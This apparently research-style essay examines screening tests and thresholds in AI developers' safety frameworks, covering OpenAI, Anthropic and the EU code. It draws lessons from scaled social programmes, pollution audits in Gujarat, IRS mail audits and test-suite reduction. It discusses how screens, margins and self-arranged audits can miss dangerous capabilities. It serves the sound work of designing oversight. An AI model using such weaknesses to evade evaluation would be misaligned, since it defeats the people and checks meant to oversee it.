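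Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, models go through automated tests before deployment, with performance levels that OpenAI sets in advance. Scoring below the level can help rule out a dangerous capability, but scoring above it does not prove that the model has one. OpenAI then weighs further evidence, such as expert red-teaming and resource-intensive outside evaluations, and makes a "holistic judgment".

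The framework stages testing less strictly than the example does. It does not limit expert work to flagged models, and its description of how OpenAI accepts risk gives no scores at which that work must begin.

OpenAI followed this sequence with its model Astra. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI ran additional evaluations and announced on September 1 that Astra was its first model to reach that level. The early warning led first to these evaluations and then to stronger safeguards.

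In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release.

### When Anthropic owes a new assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its timing on both the calendar and changes in its models. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, requires a report on the company's overall risks every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis in two situations:

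- It publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those models. The analysis is then due within 30 days.

Earlier versions had more mechanical triggers. From October 2024, a comprehensive assessment was due after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.

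Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months because teams were prioritizing frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. That is a reason not to repeat the full test every three months, but a short automated screen could still run much more often.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that three to six months is a long gap when new models come out every two months, and that the effective-compute checkpoints have gone. The separate analyses partly fill the gap, but Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly more capable".

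### Reduced duties in the EU code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, uses screening tests mainly to add scrutiny. Developers who sign the code run "lighter-touch" tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a wider group of users. Worrying results or serious incidents lead to a deeper assessment. Even if a model passes these tests, the developer must still complete the full assessment before putting it on the market.

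A screen can reduce a developer's duties when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
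- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The developer can then skip independent outside evaluation of that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update to its safety report. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The comparison is only as reliable as the reference model, which may have been released before the code existed and so never fully assessed under it. Small increases could also add up if each new model became the reference for the next. Comparing every model with the original reference would prevent this.

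### Setting and checking a threshold

Setting a threshold starts with the ability that would be dangerous. One of OpenAI's levels, for example, is meaningful help for novices with basic technical training in creating known biological or chemical threats. The tester then looks for a screen score below which models very rarely have that ability. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous models but sends more safe ones to the full test, as in this invented extension of the example:

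| Cut-off score | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Average cost | Staged sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 8% | 20.2 | 72% |
| 50 | 95% | 20% | 32.5 | 85.5% |
| 40 | 99% | 45% | 55.4 | 89.1% |

Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 requires about 900 more units for each extra dangerous model found. Lowering it again to 40 requires about 6,400, and testing every model without the screen requires about 50,000. The best cut-off therefore depends on how much harm a missed model would do.

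To check a screen's cut-off, the tester needs models already known to be dangerous, and these are scarce. If only 20 are available and the screen flags them all, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 86%. To show that its sensitivity is at least 95%, the screen would have to flag 59 dangerous models without missing any.

The cut-off also needs a margin for progress between tests. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 70, gain 3 points a month, and their scores may be 4 points too low. With a screen every six months, the cut-off should be 70 − 18 − 4, or 48. With a monthly screen it can be 63, so screening more often can reduce the number of full tests by sending fewer safe models to them.

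Real margins are harder to calculate. The EU code requires a margin that accounts for later improvements in the model, under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, but gives no figure. Anthropic used to specify a sixfold buffer but dropped it in 2024, saying the science was not mature enough to determine the right size.

### Why thresholds go stale

As models improve, all of them can end up above the cut-off. In the example, the screen would then flag every model, and staged testing would use 105 units per model, 5 more than running the full evaluation without a screen.

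EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter intended it for about 5 to 15 companies, but they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. They suggest raising the threshold or adding measures of capability.

A pass can also become less reassuring even if the screen stays equally accurate. If the share of dangerous models rises from 10% to 50%, the share of passing models that are dangerous rises from 0.7% to 5.9%. Better tools or a larger computing budget can make a model dangerous after it has passed, so the EU code treats both as possible reasons to reassess it. Major improvements in test methods can also be a reason.

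A threshold based on how much a model helps people becomes harder to reach as people gain access to better AI, because each new model adds less to what they can already do. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests comparing new models with the best models of 2023 for one of its thresholds on biological and chemical weapons.

### Full tests for some models that pass

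Running the full test on a random sample of the models that pass the screen is a direct way to find out what the screen misses. In the original example, 725 of the 1,000 models pass. Fully testing a tenth of them would raise the average cost from 32.5 units to about 39.8 and find an average of 0.45 additional dangerous models. This is an inefficient way to catch individual models.

The main benefit of the random tests is that they can show when the screen has stopped working. If the screen flagged only half of the dangerous models, the random tests would find 4.5 of them on average, and the chance of finding at least one would rise from 38% to 99%.

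The same policy provides little warning when there are few models. If a developer has 20 models and two are dangerous, a screen that misses half of dangerous models would let one through on average. Randomly testing a tenth of the models that pass would find it 9% of the time, and testing half would find it 45% of the time. A small group of leading developers therefore needs to randomly test a large share of the models that pass, or have a regulator pool their results.

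Someone other than the developer should pick models at random for the full test, and only after the screen, so that nobody can prepare only the models due for it. The full test should also use different methods from the screen. If both miss the same problems, the random tests will find nothing and add to the false assurance. The EU's exemption for similar models would be a good place to start. A regulator could send a random share of the exempt models for outside evaluation.

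### Fixed triggers or judgement

Developers and their critics disagree about how to judge whether a model is dangerous once the fixed tests are saturated.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far" from the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. Anthropic had already decided in 2024 to stop specifying the tests in advance. It argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one. The current policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is low.

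thezvi accepts that nobody knows where all the limits should be, but replies that a company can always convince itself if a release matters enough. In thezvi's view, the purpose of fixed levels was to bind Anthropic even when keeping to them became expensive. thezvi also notes that the new policy no longer covers cyber operations, and suggests that this may be because the model would pass every test. That is a guess about motive.

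*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, partly defends the change. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep, though the effect will depend on how Anthropic and its competitors behave.

Vague triggers were common before this change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so their practice may be better or worse.

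A saturated test can still clear a weak model, and comparing models' correct solutions can still reveal some differences between them. But the score doesn't show how far above the cut-off a strong model is, so developers are right that the score alone cannot settle the question.

That is a reason to run the full test, but a weak reason to replace it with judgement. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. This is a cautious default when a screening test is saturated. A developer could keep the flexibility that Anthropic wants by using judgement to add full tests but never to cancel one that a fixed trigger requires. Anthropic accepts that companies may disagree about what makes a good argument, and recommends that third parties eventually decide.

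## When social and health programmes were delivered more cheaply

Governments and charities have spent decades turning promising social and health programmes into versions they can afford to offer widely. A pilot may have experienced staff with small caseloads, closely supervised by the programme's inventors, while the larger version often has newly trained staff with more clients and less supervision. Researchers have measured the results of both versions in several fields, although it is often hard to separate the effect of a cut from the effects of other changes.

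### Fidelity, core components and voltage drop

Fidelity is how closely staff deliver a programme as its designers intended. In *Results from a randomized controlled trial of functional family therapy in Norway*, supervisors gave therapists two fidelity scores from 0 to 6, one for how competently they applied the therapy's central ideas and one for how fully they carried out its set tasks. The scores can differ because a therapist can complete every task but do it badly.

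A core component is a part of a programme that produces its effect, so removing it makes the programme work less well. Staff can drop or adapt the other parts with little loss. Core components are hard to identify by observation. *Core Elements of Family Therapy for Adolescent Behavioral Health Problems* (2021) drew its elements from sessions in which expert clinicians followed the treatment closely. Those sessions show what experts do, but finding out which parts help patients requires trials that remove or vary them.

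Economists call the loss of effect between a pilot and a large-scale programme a "voltage drop". *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs* (List, 2026) cites List's earlier estimate that 50 to 90% of results across many fields lose some of their effect at scale. The estimate does not measure how much of the effect is lost.

A voltage drop does not prove that someone cut a core component. The Center for Global Development's *Scaling Programs Effectively* reviews two books on the subject and sets out four possible causes:

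- The pilot's success was due to chance. The car company Chrysler tried a wellness programme for employees that seemed to work in the first pilot but had no effect in the next three.
- The programme changed, because staff delivered it less carefully or managers dropped parts of it.
- The participants changed. Free daycare may help children who would otherwise sit in front of a television more than children whose parents would have paid for daycare anyway.
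- The scale itself changed the effect. Training a few engineers may raise their earnings a lot, but training many more may raise them less.

Only the second cause can be a direct result of cheaper delivery.

### Family therapy in Washington State

In 1997, Washington's legislature began funding programmes for young offenders that had reduced reoffending elsewhere, usually in small pilots. Fourteen juvenile courts chose Functional Family Therapy, in which a therapist meets the family about 12 times over 90 days. The therapist first motivates the family to change, then teaches it to handle a specific problem, and finally helps it apply those skills more widely. The therapy cost an average of $2,100 per family. The company behind the therapy trained and supervised the therapists but did not work directly with the families.

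The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Outcome Evaluation of Washington State's Research-Based Programs for Juvenile Offenders* (2004) used a shortage of therapy places to form a control group. Court staff sent eligible young people to therapy until the therapists were fully booked, and those who came later received the courts' usual services. The researchers counted felony (serious crime) convictions for offences committed over the next 18 months, and adjusted the rates for differences in age, sex and risk between the groups.

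| Group | Young people | Felony reconviction rate | *p*-value (compared with control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 313 | 27.0% | – |
| Family therapy, all therapists | 387 | 24.2% | 0.40 |
| Therapists rated competent | 181 | 16.7% | 0.01 |
| Therapists rated not competent or borderline | 206 | 31.5% | 0.30 |

The *p*-values come from the report's appendices, by Barnoski (2004). Each is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 0.05.

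Across all therapists, the therapy had no significant effect. Young people whose therapists were rated competent had a reconviction rate 38% lower than the control group's, a statistically significant difference. With the other therapists, the rate was 31.5%, compared with 27.0% in the control group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The Washington State Institute for Public Policy nevertheless warned that incompetent delivery may increase reoffending. It estimated that the therapy gained $10.69 for every dollar spent when therapists were competent and lost $4.18 when they were not. The estimated loss depends on the increase in reoffending that was not statistically significant. The main report also marks a rise in violent felonies, from 5.5% to 9.5%, as significant at the 0.05 level, but Barnoski gives its *p*-value as 0.081.

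The evidence that the two groups of therapists had different results is stronger. The estimates in the appendices imply that a gap as large as that between 16.7% and 31.5% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This does not show that competence caused the gap, because families were not randomly assigned to therapists. The researchers adjusted for the fact that the competent therapists saw young people at somewhat higher risk, but the groups may also have differed in unrecorded ways.

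The ratings were also imprecise. A state employee and the company's consultants rated the therapists from memory, although the employee did so before knowing the results. Only 33 therapists treated the 387 families, so a few unusual therapists could have affected the averages. Five therapists rated below competent had low reconviction rates among their cases, and two rated competent had high rates.

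A cheaper programme in the same study showed a similar pattern. Aggression Replacement Training, a ten-week group course, cost about $745 per person. The felony reconviction rate was 18.8% in the 21 courts rated competent and 26.5% in the other five, compared with 24.8% in the control group. But the researchers asked for these ratings only after noticing that results varied between courts, and one expert rated each court as a whole.

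Both comparisons are evidence about what a state risks by saving money on choosing, training or supervising staff. They don't measure the effect of a budget cut, because the study used the same average cost for competent and incompetent delivery.

### The state's later evaluations

Two later studies did not find the same link between competence and reoffending. *Functional Family Therapy in a Probation Setting* (Peterson, 2017) followed young people who started the therapy between 2010 and 2012. Their felony reconviction rate was 15.2%, which was not significantly different from the 18.4% in a matched group. Young people whose therapists had followed the model closely did not differ significantly from the matched group either.

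The rating system may have been partly to blame. Supervisors scored therapists from the therapists' own notes instead of recordings, and nobody had formally checked whether the scores were valid. Peterson could also match only 79.5% of participants to their therapists.

The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Washington State's Functional Family Therapy Program* (2023) compared 5,835 cases in which young people took part in the therapy with 21,991 in which they were eligible but did not. Within 18 months, 53.3% of the first group had reoffended, counting minor offences as well as felonies, compared with 43.2% of the second. The reoffending rate was 9.4 percentage points above the comparison group's for those with less competent therapists, 11.4 points above for those with competent ones and 11.2 points above for those with highly competent ones.

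This does not show that the therapy caused crime. Young people and their probation counsellors chose the programme together, so those who chose family therapy may already have been more likely to reoffend. By then, most young people in the courts were receiving some treatment, whereas the 2004 control group had received only usual court services. Courts may also have sent the hardest cases to the best therapists, which would hide any benefit from the therapists' competence.

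Evidence from elsewhere raises doubts about the therapy itself. In *Functional Family Therapy for families of youth (age 11–18) with behaviour problems*, Littell, Pigott and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 studies and found no consistent benefit or harm compared with other treatments, though they rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. They also questioned whether the available measures of competence are valid, and cited a study in which how closely therapists followed the model was unrelated to results.

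The 2004 study therefore suggests that competent delivery matters, but later work has not confirmed this. If the full therapy is no better than the alternatives, delivering it more faithfully will not help, and a cheaper version would lose no benefit.

### Home visits for young children

A programme in Jamaica sent visitors to families' homes to encourage parents to play and talk with their young children. The children benefited greatly later in life, but fewer than 70 took part. According to the Center for Global Development, a version for 700 children in Colombia had less than a third of the effect, and a version for 70,000 in Peru had an even smaller effect.

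The Peruvian programme, Cuna Más, began in 2012 and served poor rural areas. Trained community workers made weekly visits and followed a curriculum based on the Jamaican one (Araujo, *Implementing Home Visiting At-Scale*). The government introduced the programme gradually and chose at random which districts would get it first, so researchers could compare those districts with the ones still waiting.

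Some of the decline between countries may come from how the studies measured effects rather than from the quality of the visits. The Jamaican researchers may have used more sensitive tests of child development. They may also have counted only children who received visits, while the later studies included families who declined them.

For example, suppose that visits raise children's scores by 0.60 standard deviations on a perfectly accurate test. If only 70% of families accept the visits, the average gain among all families offered them is 0.42. If the test is also less accurate, so that only 64% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between children, the measured gain shrinks by a further fifth, to about 0.34. The measured effect has then fallen by more than 40%, even though the quality of the visits has not changed.

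The Center for Global Development still considers weaker delivery the most likely cause. Training and supervision declined as the programmes grew, while administration and purchasing became more complicated. Political pressure to expand quickly often lowered quality.

No experiment has separated these causes. The comparison between Peruvian districts can show whether the programme worked as delivered, but not whether better supervision would have improved it. The comparison between countries can't isolate the effect of the change in supervision, because the families, tests and scale also differed.

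A trial in Denver led by David Olds, published in 2002, tested one possible saving, using less qualified home visitors. It randomly assigned 735 low-income women expecting their first child to visits from nurses, visits from less trained workers or no visits. Both kinds of visitor followed the same programme from pregnancy until the child's second birthday. The less trained workers typically had about half the effect of the nurses, and their results were rarely statistically significant. Because the trial recruited all the women in the same way and measured them with the same tests, differences in population, scale or measurement cannot easily explain the gap.

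### Loans for seasonal migration in Bangladesh

In northern Bangladesh, food is expensive and work is scarce in the weeks before the main harvest. Many landless families send someone to work elsewhere, but others cannot afford the journey. The No Lean Season programme offered them a small interest-free loan, enough for transport and a few nights' lodging.

*Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) compares two pilots with the expanded programme. The pilots, in 2008 and 2014, covered about 7,000 households and raised the share sending a migrant by 25 to 40 percentage points, from about 35%. In 2017 and 2018, a local microfinance lender ran the programme for more than 150,000 households a year. It raised the share by at most 12 points in 2018, and by less in 2017.

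The expansion was itself a randomised trial, which let the researchers test several explanations:

- Scale: if thousands of extra migrants had used up the available jobs, untreated villages close to treated ones should have sent fewer people. They sent slightly more.
- Changes over time: households had become wealthier, and there had been more rain before the harvest. The researchers estimated how the pilot's effect varied between kinds of household, then applied those estimates to the later population. This predicted an effect close to the pilot's, so the changes they could observe do not explain the fall.
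- Place: in 2018 the loans had no effect in districts added after the pilots, although the households there looked similar. This limited the programme's overall benefit, but it cannot explain the fall to 12 points in the original districts.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of that fall to how loan officers chose whom to approach. Each officer covered more households than in the pilots, with less direct oversight. The lender judged officers by how many migration loans they made, so the safest way to do well was to lend to people who already planned to travel. Those loans counted as successes but did not change whether anyone migrated.

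Suppose an officer makes 40 loans in a village of 100 households. If 28 go to households that would otherwise have stayed at home, migration rises by 28 percentage points. If only 12 do, it rises by 12 points, but the officer's record still shows 40 loans. The real records had the same limitation in 2018, when they showed no drop in the rate of lending compared with the pilots.

A survey supports this explanation. Just over half of the households that should have received an offer remembered one, and households with a history of migration were more likely to remember. The researchers estimate that officers' outreach was almost twice as intensive for households that would have migrated anyway as for those that needed the loan. The estimate assumes that the mix of households had not changed since the pilots, and the paper is a preliminary draft.

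The lender aimed to offer the same loan as in the pilots. The harm came from a change in oversight combined with a target that rewarded officers for reaching the wrong people.

### Depression therapy from trained non-specialists

The SUMMIT trial tested cheaper, non-specialist therapists for women with depression during pregnancy or in the year after birth. The treatment was behavioural activation, a short therapy that helps people return to activities they find rewarding or meaningful. The trial's protocol, *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)*, describes the specialists as psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers with at least five years' experience of therapy. The non-specialists were nurses and midwives with no formal training in mental health care.

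*Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression* (Singla, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,230 participants in the United States and Canada. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a specialist or a non-specialist, and to sessions in person or by video, which separated the effect of the therapist's background from that of meeting online. Everyone came from the same clinics and took the same tests, so the comparison avoided the changes that complicate the home-visiting results.

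It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a cheaper version is worse by more than the largest loss of effect that researchers decided beforehand to accept. Here that limit, called the non-inferiority margin, was 0.89 points on a depressive symptom scale from 0 to 30. This was 10% of the average score in the specialists' group three months after each person entered the trial.

Both groups started with average scores of nearly 16. After three months, average scores were 9.27 with non-specialists and 8.91 with specialists, a difference of 0.36 points. The upper limit for the difference was 0.86, just inside the margin.

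That narrow pass depends on the statistical method. The published figures imply that 0.86 is a one-sided 95% limit. A stricter two-sided 95% interval would extend to about 0.96, just outside the margin. After adjustment for differences between participants, that limit would be about 0.85, inside the margin. The practical conclusion depends less on this choice, because the lowest estimate Singla and colleagues cite for a clinically important difference is 1.4 points.

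Video sessions also stayed within the allowed margin. They were worse than in-person sessions by an average of 0.23 points, with an upper limit of 0.77. The researchers had widened the margin from 10% to 13% because of the pandemic, but the result met the original margin too.

The cheaper version kept the same treatment manual, training in how to use it and a similar number of sessions. It also gave the non-specialists structured supervision from an expert, while the specialists got advice only when they asked for it. The non-specialists followed the treatment more closely, perhaps because of that supervision or because they had no earlier habits to unlearn. The trial therefore supports replacing specialists with supervised non-specialists, but not removing the supervision as well.

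Fidelity scores, which measured how closely therapists followed the manual, were not correlated with patients' symptoms at three months, so a clinic that checked only these scores would have learned little about how its patients were doing.

The results may not apply to everyone, since about 70% of participants had a university degree. The published results also cover only the first three months. The saving is smaller than the difference in wages, because someone has to pay for the supervision. *Protocol for an economic evaluation of scalable strategies to improve mental health* describes a separate study of costs that was planned.

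### Which cuts did damage

The Denver and SUMMIT trials, which seem to disagree about using less qualified staff, differed in who counted as less qualified and in the work those staff did. Nurses were the expensive option in Denver but part of the cheaper option in SUMMIT. SUMMIT's therapists used a short manual to treat one condition, while Denver's visitors helped families with many problems over more than two years. Replacing specialists is probably safer when the task is narrow and the replacements already have related professional experience.

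Weaker supervision is the most commonly suspected reason that the programmes lost their effect. Supervision matters most when staff make choices that managers cannot easily see, such as which household to approach or how to respond to a reluctant parent. But none of these studies varied supervision alone, so they do not prove that it is a core component. Supervision is also hard to maintain. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* describes overburdened health systems struggling to preserve quality and fidelity while expanding a similar treatment.

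Managers who count only activity can miss the damage. Loans, visits and completed sessions are easy to record, but their numbers can stay constant while the benefit disappears. An AI developer can make the same mistake by counting the tests it runs instead of the problems those tests find.

SUMMIT avoided this mistake by measuring patients' symptoms under both versions at the same time. The Bangladesh programme also kept a randomised control group as it grew, which is how researchers discovered that lending had continued but lost most of its effect.

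## When inspections, audits and tests outside AI were cut back

Inspections and tax audits are a closer match for AI testing than social programmes are, because a polluting factory or a tax evader gains by misleading whoever checks, while families in therapy have little reason to hide how they are doing. Software tests and cancer screening resemble AI testing in a different way, since both look for a few serious problems among many cases that are fine.

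### Who chose and paid the auditor in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. Taking and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. With fees that low, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

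Working with the state regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund and nothing from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeats backchecks.
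- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also ran backchecks at plants under the usual system, where auditors did not expect them. The backchecks put 56% of readings there within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%. Many of the false readings were narrow passes. The table gives the share of readings for airborne particles that fell just inside the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

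| System | Auditors' readings | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the reform cut the gap between auditors' results and backchecks from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

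About six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the usual system. A few of the plants under the usual system had extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power at about one plant in ten.

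The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every reformed plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because backchecks achieve little if a lenient auditor still wins repeat business, and random assignment does little good if the fee does not cover the work. Two of the changes may have had effects of their own. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, though the researchers had no randomised comparison for this. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the usual system after engineers had recently backchecked one of their clients in that group.

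Under both systems, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters only on the day of the visit. The backchecks avoided this problem because they were unannounced.

### More inspections of the same kind

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the regulator's own inspections. They doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random, and compliance with the pollution limits rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

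Their explanation is that the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. Left to its own judgement, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year and may have made ten visits to those it expected to pollute most. The researchers modelled this behaviour and estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random, even though the regulator had poor information about plants' pollution.

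The two experiments do not clearly show that independence works and frequency does not. The audit reform raised the share of readings within the limits by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Its benefit came from very dirty plants that cut their pollution, often while remaining above the limits. The reform also nearly doubled the fee per audit, so auditors had more money for the work as well as more independence.

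The experiments show that the number of inspections is a poor measure of protection. The reform lowered pollution without leading more plants to submit audits, whereas doubling inspections achieved little when the extra visits were assigned at random. An inspectorate that has to save money would lose less by cutting random visits than by cutting those its inspectors choose, as long as it keeps a few random ones to find out what the inspectors miss.

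The Gujarat results give reason to worry about audits that an AI developer arranges for itself. OpenAI chose the organisations that serve as its embedded assessors and agreed the scope of their work with them. Nothing suggests that these assessors falsify results, and their right to publish unfavourable findings is a protection. But no independent party repeats a sample of their measurements, as the researchers in Gujarat did to discover the false readings.

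### Tax audits by mail

In the 1990s, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did more than 80% of its audits of individuals in person. By 2023, it did about 85% of them by mail. A mail audit costs an average of $564, compared with $6,418 for one in person, and usually covers fewer issues.

An audit can recover unpaid tax and change what the taxpayer reports in later years. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) measured the second effect among about 380,000 self-employed Americans. For the 2014 tax year, the IRS audited just over 3,000 of them in person and almost 14,000 by mail.

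The IRS picks people for audit partly by risk, so a simple comparison with everyone else would mislead. The researchers gave more weight to unaudited taxpayers who resembled the audited ones, using over 200 variables that included the IRS's own risk scores. They then compared how reported tax changed in each group over time. The results depended on whether the audit began before or after the taxpayer had filed the next year's return:

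| Audit | Began before the next return | Began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Up 42% on average over two years | Up 21% |
| By mail | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Up 26% in the first year |

Audits of returns from 2010 to 2013 gave similar results.

The IRS can do about 11 audits by mail for the price of one in person, but their effect on reported tax seems to depend on when they begin. The study's averages imply that 11 late mail audits raise reported tax by about $14,200 in the first year, compared with about $1,600 for one late audit in person, and that 11 early mail audits lower it by about $2,200 over two years. These figures leave out the tax the audits recover, and the IRS may send early and late audits to different kinds of people.

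Nobody knows why early mail audits failed. Their impersonal format and narrow scope cannot fully explain it, because late mail audits have the same features and work well. The researchers also ruled out differences in the tax issues that early and late audits cover. They think psychological causes are more plausible but did not test any.

Taxpayers treat in-person and mail audits differently. Beer and colleagues cite a survey in which most people the IRS had audited in person remembered being audited, while most of those it had audited by mail said they never had been. According to another source they cite, 40% of people who receive a mail audit never respond.

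### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

The fall in reported tax after early mail audits suggests that a weak check can be worse than no check. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019) bears on this more directly, because it studied about 7,500 self-employed taxpayers and separated audits by what they found. It estimated that when an audit led to a demand for more tax, the taxpayer's reported income the next year was 64% higher than it would otherwise have been. Beer and colleagues write in their 2025 article that the earlier study also found that compliance fell after audits that failed to detect evasion.

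One possible reason is that audited taxpayers learn how much the authority can detect, a question Kasper and Alm studied in their 2022 work on audit effectiveness. But they also learn that audits happen, and the two lessons have opposite effects on compliance.

Suppose a tax evader believes that the IRS audits one return in ten and that audits always find hidden income, so the perceived risk of getting caught is 10%. The IRS then audits the evader and misses the hidden income, and the evader decides that audits find it only half the time. If nothing else changes, the perceived risk falls to 5%. But if the experience also convinces the evader that the IRS audits three returns in ten, the perceived risk rises to 15%, and the audit deters evasion even though it missed the income.

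In laboratory experiments, some people also report less income just after a tax audit, apparently because they think a second one is unlikely so soon. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, and it could happen after a thorough audit as well as a weak one.

Several findings count against a general rule that weak audits backfire. Most studies find that audits raise reported income. Beer and colleagues estimated an overall increase of roughly 15% after one year in the sample of 7,500 taxpayers. Mail audits also help on average. About half begin early, so combining the early and late results gives an increase of around $600 per audit in the first year.

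The evidence for reversal also has a weakness, because an audit that finds nothing may have missed evasion, or the taxpayer may have been honest. An honest taxpayer who had been paying a little extra to be safe might stop after a clean audit, which would look the same in the data as an evader growing bolder. The researchers observed the tax people reported, not their true income, and they could not randomly assign which audits would find something.

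Reversal after a weak check is therefore possible for some groups but not typical. It differs from false assurance because the inspected party correctly learns that the check is weak. An AI developer whose flawed model passed an outside audit might likewise put less effort into finding flaws, but the tax studies cannot show how likely that is.

### Software test suites cut in half

Programmers keep large collections of automatic tests, called test suites, and run them after each change to a program. Many of the tests overlap, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the redundant ones. The usual approach is to start with an empty suite and add tests until it runs every line of code that the full suite runs.

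In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about how much fault detection is lost when software test suites are reduced. Wong, Horgan and colleagues, in *Effect of Test Set Minimization on Fault Detection Effectiveness*, asked whether the number of tests or the amount of code they cover determines how many faults they find. They found no significant loss from removing tests that added no coverage. Rothermel and colleagues found that reduced suites could be far worse at detecting faults. Both groups planted faults in programs, one at a time, and counted how many each suite caught. Later studies also used planted faults, so they could not show what a reduced suite would miss in ordinary use.

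*Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution* (Shi, Gyori and colleagues, 2018) used the histories of 32 open-source projects. Whenever a programmer submits a change, a server builds the program and runs the tests, and the build fails if any test fails. The researchers went back to 321 points in the projects' past, worked out which tests each reduction method would have removed, and checked whether the remaining tests would have caught the problems in 1,478 later failed builds.

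Cutting a test that would later have failed does not always mean missing the fault, because another test may still catch it. In one project, a method for cutting tests would have kept 334 of 753. One later build failed only a single test, which the method would have removed, so the programmers would have seen nothing wrong. In another build, nine tests failed and the method would have kept only one of them. All nine failures came from the same mistake, which a one-line change fixed, so one warning would probably have been enough.

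The researchers therefore counted misses in several ways. The lowest count includes only builds in which every failing test was gone. The highest treats each failing test as a separate fault, so removing any of them counts as a miss. The ranges cover four versions of each method and leave out builds in which only newly written tests failed:

| What the reduced suite had to preserve | Tests kept | Planted faults missed | Failed builds missed, lowest count | Failed builds missed, highest count |
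|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every line of code the full suite ran | 51.9% | 2.7% | 21.3–26.1% | 45.2–52.2% |
| Every planted fault the full suite caught | 61.1% | None, by design | 10.5–13.1% | 34.3–36.2% |

The bottom row is more troubling because its reduced suites caught every planted fault that the full suites caught, yet would have missed at least one in ten real failed builds. A developer who judged the cut by planted faults alone would have concluded that it lost no protection.

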